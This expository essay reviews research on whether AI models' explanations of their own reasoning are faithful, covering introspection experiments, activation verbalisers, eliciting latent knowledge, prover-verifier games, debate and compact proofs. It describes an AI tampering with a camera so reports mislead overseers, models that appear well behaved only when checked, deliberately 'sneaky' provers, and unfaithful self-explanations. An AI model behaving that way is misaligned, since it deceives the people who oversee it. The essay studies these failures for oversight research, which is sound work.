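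Average gains can also hide individual failures. Suppose a predictor gets 70 out of 100 predictions right without explanations and 80 with them. The explanations may have corrected 15 wrong predictions and spoiled five right ones. Someone who reads hundreds of explanations to learn a model's habits will benefit overall, but someone who reads only one, about a decision that matters, cannot tell from the text whether it will correct or mislead them.

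Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that current tests measure faithfulness at all. Many tests remove the words that an explanation identifies as important and check whether the answer changes. But the answer may change by chance, or because someone removed a comma. It may also stay the same for a new reason, as when a model guesses that a review is favourable after researchers remove every word expressing an opinion.

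These objections are weaker against the simulatability results, because Mayne and colleagues used mostly real cases, varied the prompts and estimated the effect of chance. A more serious limitation for mathematics is that their questions had only two possible answers and concerned short lists of facts. They regard extending the method to free text as an open problem. An account of how a model found a proof may cover thousands of choices, many with no fixed list of alternatives.

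Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a model's explanation as an argument for people to evaluate, rather than a report of what happened inside the model. This suits mathematics, because an argument can be sound regardless of how the model reached its answer. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is a sound argument that 36 + 59 = 95, and a child could learn addition from it. But an engineer who relied on such an account to find out why Claude got another sum wrong would be looking for a step that Claude may never have taken.

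## Can a model be trained to describe its own workings better than an outsider can?

Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no special training in describing themselves, and found that an outside model's explanations were about nine tenths as useful as a model's own. In another experiment, training models to describe themselves raised the share of correct answers from 9% to 83%. But training also improves an outsider's descriptions, and researchers disagree about whether the remaining gap shows that models can observe their own workings.

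### What a fair test requires

The claim in dispute is the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain that model's computations (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*).

A model can therefore describe itself correctly without introspecting. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that says it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers. If its training data included many corrections of such sums, anyone who had read the data could say the same. The paper counts the statement as introspection only if a stronger model with the same training data would not make it.

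### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models about hypothetical behaviour. Suppose a model would continue the words "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask what the second character of its response would be, and the model must answer without first writing out the response or any reasoning. The correct answer is "u". The researchers also asked whether the model would give an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

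Before training, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompts it had not seen in training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. For comparison, they trained other models on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model to predict | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
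|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the gap can't be due to one of them being more capable. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000.

The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour.

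Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. In its early layers the model computes the answer it would give, "Fuji", and in later layers it picks out the second letter. An outside model can't do this as well, because its own answer might have been "Everest". But a model that simulates itself only has to produce its usual answer and identify some property of it, without observing how it arrived at that answer.

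This explanation fits the cases where self-prediction failed. Trained models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of a response, probably because they cannot compute that much text internally before answering. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. A long proof is far harder to simulate than a story. Binder and colleagues point out that for the short answers where self-prediction worked, one could simply run the model and read its answer.

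### Reporting what a decision depended on

Predicting an answer is different from saying what influenced it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) describe what they consider the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, an experiment on influences by Plunkett and colleagues. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between two options on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person cared about one kind of purchase, such as condos or refrigerators, with five measurable attributes. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and trained the models on choices that followed those weights, without showing them the weights.

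The models learned to choose as intended, with a correlation of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini between the intended weights and those estimated from their choices. In new conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. These reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 and 0.50, so they were clearly informative but had large errors. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for imaginary people whose weights the examples did not cover. It also improved the models' reports about preferences the researchers had not trained into them, so the models had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

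Because the weights were random, common sense about what buyers want would not have helped. Models without the first round of training gave reports that barely correlated with the weights. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that while learning to choose a certain way, the model may also have stored a fact such as "this buyer dislikes noise" and later retrieved it. It could then report its weights accurately without observing any particular decision.

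An outsider who could ask for enough choices could also estimate the weights, as the researchers did. Song and colleagues have proposed a stricter standard that accounts for this, under which a model's self-report must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

### Describing the numbers inside a model

Li, Guo and colleagues asked about the computation itself. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for features, which are directions in these lists that correspond to a recurring property of the text. For example, a feature strongly active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might represent city names.

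The model under study is the target, and a second model, the explainer, learns to answer questions about it. The explainer may start as a copy of the target or as a different model. The questions are of three kinds, and each has a correct answer that does not depend on what any model says about itself:

- **What does a feature encode?** The researchers took features of Llama 3.1 8B, with automatically generated descriptions, from an online collection called Neuronpedia. They inserted each feature's numbers into the explainer's input, where a word would normally go, and trained it to produce the description. They then tested it on 1,550 features that they had kept out of the training.
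- **What does changing an activation do?** The target reads "Paris is the capital of" and predicts "France". The researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the prediction changes, perhaps to "Italy". The explainer must predict the result.
- **Which words in the input mattered?** The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: A", and then answers it again without the hint. The explainer must predict whether removing the hint changes the answer, and to what.

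The feature scores below are a language model's ratings, out of 100, of how closely each description matched Neuronpedia's. The other scores are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Question | Target | Trained copy of the target | Trained different model | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a feature encodes | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
| Effect of changing activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.0% |
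| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 8.9% |

The copies did best on all three kinds of question and learned faster. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score for feature descriptions and Qwen reached 35%. The hint results stand out because earlier experiments had found that models often use hints without mentioning them. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that removing it would change the answer in about half.

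Training changes the explainer but not the target, so a trained copy describes the model as it was before training. Li, Guo and colleagues chose this design because they thought explaining existing models was more useful. But the scores don't measure how well the descriptions fit the trained copy, whose answers may have changed.

The feature scores also depend on imperfect labels. In another test, a program used the descriptions to predict where each feature would be active. It did slightly better with the trained Llama's descriptions than with the Neuronpedia descriptions that Llama had learned from. A score of 76 therefore measures agreement with another fallible method. Also, a description of what activates a feature does not explain how the model uses it.

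### Is it self-knowledge or similarity?

In the same experiment, two close relatives of the target described its features about as well as a copy of the target did. This counts against the hypothesis, because a model with special access to its own features should describe them better than its relatives do. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the target's family, scored 77.0, and a version of the target with extra training in following instructions scored 77.1. The copy scored 76.2, and the differences are within the margin of error.

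Similarity to the target may be what helps. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B uses longer lists of numbers, so the researchers had to add a converter to put the target's activations into its format. The large model scored 63.9 when the converter started from random values, and 74.1 when they trained the converter beforehand to match up the two models' activations. So a good part of the outsider's disadvantage came from poor conversion of the activations.

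Singh and colleagues similarly argue that a model has an advantage in experiments of this type because it already uses its own way of encoding information as numbers, which an outsider has to learn to read. They attribute this advantage to the architecture and do not regard it as evidence of introspection. They did not test this argument, but the converter results support it.

The argument works less well for the questions about hints. These consist only of text, so the outsider had no activations to translate, yet the gap was largest on these questions, at 25 percentage points. Self-simulation may explain this gap better. A copy of Qwen would answer most multiple-choice questions as Qwen does, so it could work out how Qwen would answer without the hint. Llama's knowledge is different, so it would often give different answers.

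Other researchers have found that models have no advantage in describing themselves once they account for similarity between models. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song and colleagues tested models without giving them any special training. They compared the models' stated judgements, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Song and colleagues also asked models to estimate their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. Barez and colleagues report that the models estimated their own temperature no better than that of other models.

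*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey, suggests that models can predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to the abstractions they have learned, and that this does not show they are aware of their own processing. This interpretation fits most of these results. If it is right, the hypothesis is true in a weak sense, and a closely related model has much the same access. Someone who doubts a model's honesty could then train a related model to describe it instead.

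### Answers that come from the wrong model

Some researchers train a separate model, called a verbaliser, to answer questions in ordinary language about a target model's activations. "Activation oracles" are one example. Verbalisers usually start as copies of the target, because copies tend to do better. An impressive answer may come from the verbaliser's own knowledge rather than from the target's activations.

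*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a standard set of test questions. In a typical question, the target reads about the United States, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. The researchers gave the same questions to an ordinary copy that saw the text but no activations. With Llama, the trained verbaliser and the ordinary copy both averaged 64%. With Ministral, the verbaliser scored 61% and the ordinary copy 68%. These questions therefore can't show whether a verbaliser has learned anything about the target beyond the text it read.

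To separate the two sources of knowledge, the researchers invented people and trained the target on their biographies. When the details fitted what a person's name suggested, the verbaliser named the right country of origin 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. Its accuracy was zero when the names and details were wholly fictional.

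They also ran the reverse test, training the verbaliser but not the target on the fictional people. A faithful verbaliser would have had nothing to report, but this one gave the "correct" details in up to 45% of cases, depending on the topic. Guessing could account for some of these, because each topic had at most ten possible answers. A user would have wrongly concluded that the target had learned these facts.

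These models were small, with about 8 billion parameters, and mostly answered short factual questions, so better training might help. But Barez and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave in changed circumstances. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents with only the transcripts.

When someone asks a verbaliser why a proof-writing model chose a lemma, the verbaliser could make the same mistake by presenting its own knowledge of mathematics as a reading of the model's activations.

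### Noticing a planted concept

Lindsey tested introspection by changing a model's activations. The researcher tells the model that a "thought" may be injected, and on some trials injects one by adding numbers to its activations that represent a concept. The model then says whether it detects anything. Some Claude models detected an injection in a substantial share of trials and rarely reported one when there was none. Because nothing in the text reveals the injection, this design rules out many of the explanations that weaken other experiments.

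Singh and colleagues agree that it does, but for introspection in the strong sense, they also require the report to come from a representation about the model's own states. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number became unusually large. Even if the rule were right every time, few people would say it was introspecting.

The researchers therefore added a third type of trial, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced the pattern found in Claude, often reported these trials as injections. The models still could not tell these prompts from injections when the researchers offered "textual manipulation" as a separate answer, so they may have been detecting only that something was odd.

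Singh and colleagues could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey used, so their experiment does not show that Claude would make the same mistake. Training might also teach a model to tell the difference. Rivera and Africa trained a Qwen model that detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues reply that such training may create a special-purpose detector instead of revealing a general ability. That objection matters more for a theory of introspection than for an engineer who needs a working detector.

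Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had sorted sentences into two groups according to the model's own activations. Given some labelled examples, the model predicted the labels of new sentences, apparently by reading its own activations. But on one set of labels, simple classifiers given only the input words did as well or better. On another set, when Singh and colleagues removed the link between the labels and the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

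### Would consistency amount to truth?

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose making agreement between a model's descriptions of itself and its behaviour a general aim of training. Developers usually reward each answer separately. Pres and colleagues would also score groups of answers together, for example with 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not, and train the model to raise its average score. A group can include a statement by the model about its other answers, such as "my accuracy on maths questions is about 70%".

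Suppose a model says that it ignores hints but follows a wrong hint on 30 questions out of 100. Training could make the model consistent either by changing its description to "I follow wrong hints about 30% of the time" or by changing its behaviour so that it does ignore hints. Pres and colleagues call the first approach self-description and the second self-alignment, and they expect each to help the other.

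Pres and colleagues warn that a model can also become consistent in a useless way, by being overly cautious. The description "I consider all the relevant factors", for example, fits almost any behaviour. They suggest combining the consistency score with ordinary rewards for helpful and specific answers.

Whether a consistent description is true depends on what it describes. A description of behaviour is true if the model's behaviour matches it on every relevant input, but training can only check a sample, and the model may behave differently elsewhere. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee honesty, and that a model could learn to appear well behaved when checked. They argue that deception becomes harder to keep up as the checks cover more situations. This is plausible, but it depends on including situations that the model does not recognise as checks.

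If training scored a model's descriptions of its computation only on whether they matched its behaviour, it would reward false accounts such as Claude's claim to have carried the 1. The score would also have to take into account the effects of changing the model's activations, as in the experiments by Li, Guo and colleagues.

Statements about mathematics also need an outside standard, because a model that calls the same false lemma true in every conversation is consistent but wrong. Pres and colleagues note that even the claim of 70% accuracy requires someone to mark the answers. For formal proofs, the kernel can check the answers, so developers could train a model to report accurately how often its proofs are valid. The kernel cannot check a model's explanation of why it tried one lemma before another, and none of these experiments trained a model to give such an explanation.

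## How can an explanation be checked without reading the whole system?

Developers could train a model to explain its proofs by rewarding the explanations people rate highly. But raters who haven't read the proof can judge only whether an explanation sounds right, so this method would reward plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful to the proof. A model might earn the highest ratings by telling people what they would have believed anyway.

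### Reporting what the model knows, or what a person would think

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrate the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. The predictor must somehow have represented the tampering to predict that video correctly. The researchers therefore want to train another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

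People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the direct translator looks up the diamond's position and answers "in the vault" or "out of the country". A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and answers with that. The two agree whenever the person would be right. If the diamond is gone but the AI has tampered with the camera in a way that nobody could notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

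When the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator. It gets full marks for reproducing the mistakes, while the direct translator loses marks for answering correctly. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a blog post about the report, describes someone who asks a human simulator for an important insight and is told that their "outgroup", the people they already dislike, causes all problems.

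The problem is hard to fix by adjusting the reward. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for example when the predictor's internal state changes. But a reporter could use that state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video, which would make its answers vary without making them more truthful.

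Christiano and colleagues constructed their example to show that a training method could fail, so it doesn't show how often models learn to simulate people. But Claude's claim to have carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 is what a human simulator would say. Readers of a 17-million-line proof are also in much the same position as the people watching the video. A specialist who expects a standard averaging argument will probably approve an explanation that attributes a bound to one, whether or not the code contains it. It is better to check the explanation against something that persuasive writing can't change, such as whether the kernel accepts a proof or what the system outputs on a new input.

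### Giving the outline to the kernel

One way to check a summary of a proof is to write its main steps as formal statements and prove that they imply the theorem, taking the steps themselves as hypotheses. If the kernel accepts this proof, a reader can know that the theorem follows from those steps without reading how the original proof establishes them.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the illustrated atlas, does this for two implications. The first derives the Riemann hypothesis from the ceiling on sums over primes in certain windows, and two kernels accepted it. The second has two hypotheses and also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, and one kernel accepted it. Together they cover the analytic part of the argument but assume the hard estimate. The complete proof does establish that estimate, but the atlas's account of the proof's parts comes mostly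 from reading the source code, and only some of those parts have been checked separately.

A kernel can accept an implication that is worthless as an explanation. It will accept "if 1 = 2, then the Riemann hypothesis is true", because anything follows from a false statement. It will also accept an outline that proves the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it. To be useful as an explanation, an outline needs hypotheses that are true and easier to understand than the theorem.

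An outline that the kernel accepts gives a valid way to prove the theorem, but it may not describe how the original proof works, even if its hypotheses are true. For example, the toy proof that n² + 3n is always even splits into cases, but the kernel would also accept an outline based on the factorisation n(n + 3).

Checking whether the proof follows the outline requires finding the outline's steps in the code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the interactive map, uses a blueprint by the GitHub user jae-63 that matches steps described by Alpöge to Lean files. It grades each match as clear, supported by names and position, or weak. However, a file's name is poor evidence of what it proves, and a file can import another without using anything important from it. In a stricter test, the kernel would check that a particular lemma in the code implies the outline's hypothesis, and a program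 would trace whether the final theorem depends on that lemma. Most of the work is in stating each step exactly, which takes someone who understands the step.

### Predicting what the system will do

An explanation of a proof, a program or a neural network should help a reader predict something about it. The normalised simulatability gain of Mayne and colleagues, whose results for 18 models appeared earlier, measures how much it helps:

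```
                   accuracy with explanation − accuracy without
normalised gain = ----------------------------------------------
                          1 − accuracy without
```

Suppose someone predicts 70% of a system's answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.09/0.30, or 30%, so the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 90% to 93% gives the same gain. If accuracy instead falls from 70% to 64%, the gain is −20%, so the explanation has increased the errors by 20%.

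The result depends heavily on the test cases. If a case differs from the original in only one respect, it can't test whether the explanation describes how several factors combine. If it differs too much, the reader needs knowledge that the explanation isn't meant to provide. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The test question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader can't predict the model's answer without knowing the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, so a wrong prediction isn't evidence against the explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore chose real cases that differed from the original in at most two features.

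The measure is also noisy when prediction is easy. If a reader already gets 980 out of 1,000 answers right, only 20 errors remain, and five lucky guesses would raise the gain by 25 percentage points.

A reader can test an explanation of a program by predicting the output for new inputs and then running the program. For a proof, the reader could predict which steps will fail after a change to an assumption, and the kernel would check the answers. Someone who wrongly believes that the toy proof factors n² + 3n can still correctly predict that the result survives when 5 replaces 3, because that follows from the mathematics. But if asked which lines of the proof need changing, the same person would look for a factorisation that isn't there. Good predictions therefore support an explanation only for the kind of question tested.

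### Changing the part that is supposed to matter

We can test an explanation more directly by changing the system. If the explanation is that an output depends on one thing and not another, changing the first should affect the output and changing the second should not. Mayne and colleagues used this test to show that GPT-5.2 had explained a moral choice incorrectly. Its explanation was a principle that had nothing to do with sex, but its choice reversed when they swapped the men and women in the scenario.

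Researchers can test an explanation of a neural network by removing a part that the explanation implies is unimportant and measuring whether accuracy changes. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied 151 very small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Their explanation is that the network gives larger numbers more attention and copies what it attends to, while the order of the numbers makes no real difference. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 60 gets roughly 12 times as much attention as 58. To test the claim about order, they set to zero the part of the attention calculation that depends on position. Average accuracy barely changed, from 99.92% to 99.93%, as the explanation implied.

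The equivalent test for a proof is to delete a lemma and run the kernel again, but this does little to separate important lemmas from trivial ones. The volunteers who looked for dead code in the Riemann proof could remove at most about 8% of it, so deleting almost anything else would break the proof. By this test, a trivial fact about fractions would count as important, just like the central idea. Changing a quantity is often more useful. For example, the windows in the Riemann proof end at Y to the power 3/2. If an explanation attributes that exponent to a particular estimate, someone could raise the exponent and see whether the proof first fails at that estimate.

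This test can miss components that matter and flag ones that don't. If two components do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, even though the output depends on having at least one of them. Setting a component to zero may also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so that it fails for an unrelated reason. Testing combinations of changes helps, but the number of tests grows quickly, since 100 components form 4,950 pairs. A test that reports average accuracy can also miss a component that matters only for a few rare inputs.

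Some self-explanations are already predictions about the effect of a change. Pres and colleagues give the examples of a model's statement that it would refuse one request but not another, and a model's prediction of how its output will change if researchers alter its activations. These claims are easy to check by making the change and observing the result.

### Translating back and asking another model

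An AI can also do some of the checking. Suppose one model describes a lemma in English, and another, which has not seen the code, turns the description back into Lean. If the kernel accepts a proof that the new statement and the original imply each other, the description has probably kept the lemma's content. The test takes little effort and is good at exposing a missing assumption, or a "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order.

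Having a second model translate a summary back into a formal statement, then comparing that with the original, works less well when the second model corrects the text. Bastounis and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra turned a proof with a wrong factorisation into a valid Lean proof without keeping the error. If a summary leaves out an assumption that textbooks always include, the second model may put it back, and the two statements will match although the summary was wrong. One precaution is to plant errors in some of the summaries first. If the planted errors disappear in translation, the test can't detect real ones either. The method also can't check summaries of proofs, because any two valid proofs of the same theorem would count as a match.

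For arguments, one can show a model both texts and ask it to look for mismatches. GPT-6 Astra found the extra derivative in the Navier–Stokes code this way within minutes. The work this saves depends on the model's error rates. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 summaries are wrong, and the model flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the others. A person then has to examine about 93 summaries instead of all 1,000. Those 93 include 45 of the wrong summaries, and the other five go unflagged.

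A second reviewer with the same error rates would leave half an error on average, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's. Models trained on similar texts may misread the same definition in the same way. The summary's author may also misread it that way, and then all three will agree on the wrong meaning.

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes a way to use an outside authority. Each example in its LeanCheck dataset has a theorem, a candidate proof, a short informal rationale and a label that records whether Lean accepted the proof. Researchers can use the label to train or audit the model's internal activations while it processes the rationale. For the game of Go, the label comes from the program KataGo, which estimates quantities such as each side's chance of winning. Lean's verdict can show that a rationale recommends an invalid proof. But a valid proof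 gets the same label whether the rationale describes its actual steps or some other argument.

### Training models to be checkable

In the theory of interactive proofs, a powerful "prover" tries to convince a weaker "verifier" that a claim is true. A good system is complete, meaning that the verifier accepts correct claims from an honest prover, and sound, meaning that no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim. The theory assumes that the verifier performs every check perfectly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when a person reviews a language model's answer, because the person can misjudge a check. It adds that an honest model can fail to answer a fair question.

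Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, turned the idea into a method for training models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics. In each round, they first trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained a much larger prover in two roles, rewarding it in both for solutions that convinced the verifier. The solutions had to be correct in the "helpful" role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. They trained the next verifier on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones.

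The researchers also asked people to judge solutions, giving them up to 45 seconds for each. When training rewarded the prover only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people became slower and less accurate at judging them. The helpful prover solved more problems than it had before training, and its solutions stayed about as easy to judge. People also found it harder to spot errors in solutions by later sneaky provers, but that result comes from a pilot with design flaws.

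Training the prover to be checkable made it less accurate, an effect the researchers call a legibility tax. Training for correct answers alone gave about 80% accuracy, against 60% for the checkable prover, according to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They propose training one model, the solver, only to get the right answer, and using another, the translator, to rewrite its solution so that a small verifier can check it. In their experiment, with much smaller models, accuracy was 57.0% for the solver and 56.9% after translation. A prover trained by a method like Kirchner and colleagues' reached 22.3%, but Kim and Lee acknowledge that it had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of the difference. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

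Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, and 99.8% of translations did. This is a much weaker standard than matching the solver's reasoning, because the translator could discard everything but the final number and write a new argument for it. Kirchner and colleagues say explicitly that their method ignores how the prover reasoned. Both methods help people judge whether an answer is right, but the kernel already checks this for a formal proof. Neither method shows that an explanation describes how the system works.

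The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and when the verifier was as powerful as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) describes related work that trains only the prover, against a fixed verifier that is guaranteed to be sound. Lean's kernel would fit that role, but it can check millions of tiny steps, so training against it would not reward a model for writing proofs that people can read.

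### Letting models argue

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI. Two models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that pointing out a flaw is easier than hiding one. Early experiments, summarised by Kirchner and colleagues, had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates between people did not make judges with limited time more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the right answer only half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that training models purely to be persuasive in debates also helped both human and AI judges find the right answer.

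Those experiments mostly used questions about a short story. The debaters' advantage was information that the judge lacked, and they could support their claims with verified quotations. With a proof, everyone has the text, but the debaters understand it better. Success with stories is therefore only modest evidence that debate would work for a difficult proof.

The structure of a proof does suit debate in one way, because it lets a critic narrow a dispute step by step. Suppose an AI has written a tree of summaries for the 17-million-line version, with four items under each summary. A critic who thinks the top summary is wrong has to show either that one of the four items below it is wrong or that the four do not support it. If the critic disputes one of the items, the debate moves down to that item. After at most about twelve levels, it reaches a few lines of code, which the judge can read.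 By then the judge has looked at fewer than 50 summaries, and nobody had to know in advance where the error was.

Debate depends on a critic that finds the error and has a reason to report it. If the debaters share a misunderstanding, they won't argue about it. The judge also has to decide correctly at every level, so even a small chance of error at each one adds up. Debate is better at finding false statements than bad emphasis, because there may be no line of code that settles whether a summary has neglected the most important idea.

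### How much an explanation shortens a proof

Gross and colleagues tested their explanation of the small transformers more strictly than by removing one component. They asked how much it helped them prove a minimum accuracy for a network. Such a proof combines a calculation on the network's parameters with a general argument that the result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. Without any understanding of the network, one can run it on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and count the correct answers. An explanation should make it possible to get a good guarantee with much less calculation.

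| Proof | What it uses about the network | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | It has separate paths, and the order of the numbers matters little | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also how attention grows with the size of a number | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The figures are averages over the 151 networks. The cubic proof is shorter because it checks only inputs that contain at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on certain of these simple inputs, it must also be right on a mixed input such as 10, 25, 60, 40. This cuts the calculation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

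The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter still, but it loses another 25 points because the explanation is only approximately true. The network's attention depends almost entirely on the size of the numbers, and the proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better when the network fitted the explanation more closely. This is useful because the guarantee then gives a numerical measure of how faithful the explanation is.

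A false explanation also can't produce a false guarantee. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues make this an explicit requirement in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). Their checking program first uses the explanation to build an idealised network. It then calculates how far the correct answer leads its rivals in that network, and how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is too large for those differences to overturn, the real network must be right too. A bad explanation makes the differences large, and the guarantee falls towards zero. The explanation's persuasiveness has no effect on the guarantee.

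Wu and colleagues used the method to settle a disagreement about how certain networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had explained these networks differently, and neither explanation led to a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues' own explanation, which accounts for what both papers had observed, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, but only for 45% of the networks. The calculation was three times faster than brute force. Wu and colleagues turned the earlier explanations into proofs themselves, so supporters of those explanations might have found stronger guarantees.

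*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 10 + 5 = 3. Earlier researchers had described what one of the layers produces but not how. The paper explains that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up strips. This explanation let the researchers bound how large the layer's error could be.

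Size is the main obstacle, because a proof has to allow for the worst combination of all the small errors, even if in practice they mostly cancel. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) bounds the error after each layer by a constant K times the error after the previous layer, plus any new error the layer adds. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 1, the bound grows from 1 after one layer to 3 after two and 1,023 after ten. Gross and colleagues met the same problem within a single layer, where the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

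The 2026 paper also tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand, by showing how to turn any crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a tool that learns one list of features to describe a network's activations in many layers at once. The guarantees for a complete model are still vacuous, meaning that they rule out nothing, though those within certain single layers are not. The researchers had more success using the proof's error term to train better crosscoders. When they kept only the strongest feature for each neuron, a crosscoder trained this way retained 63% of its performance in one layer, compared with 10% after ordinary training. Their main model had 33 million parameters and wrote simple children's stories, so the method is still far from working on a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

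### Which check suits which claim

| Method | What it can establish | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal implications | The steps of an outline, if true, prove the theorem | Stating each step exactly | The proof takes a different route |
| Prediction | The explanation helps people anticipate the system | Many well-chosen test cases | A wrong mechanism that predicts the same answers |
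| Changing a part | The output depends on that part | Another run for every change | Back-up parts and rare inputs |
| Back-translation or a second model | A description matches a passage of code | Minutes of computing, and people to review what it flags | Mistakes that the models share |
| Prover-verifier games and debate | An answer is right, or a disputed claim is wrong | Training the models, and a judge's time | How the answer came about, and flaws that nobody raises |
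| Compact proofs | An explanation accounts for a network's accuracy on a defined task | Expert work on each network | Anything outside the defined task |

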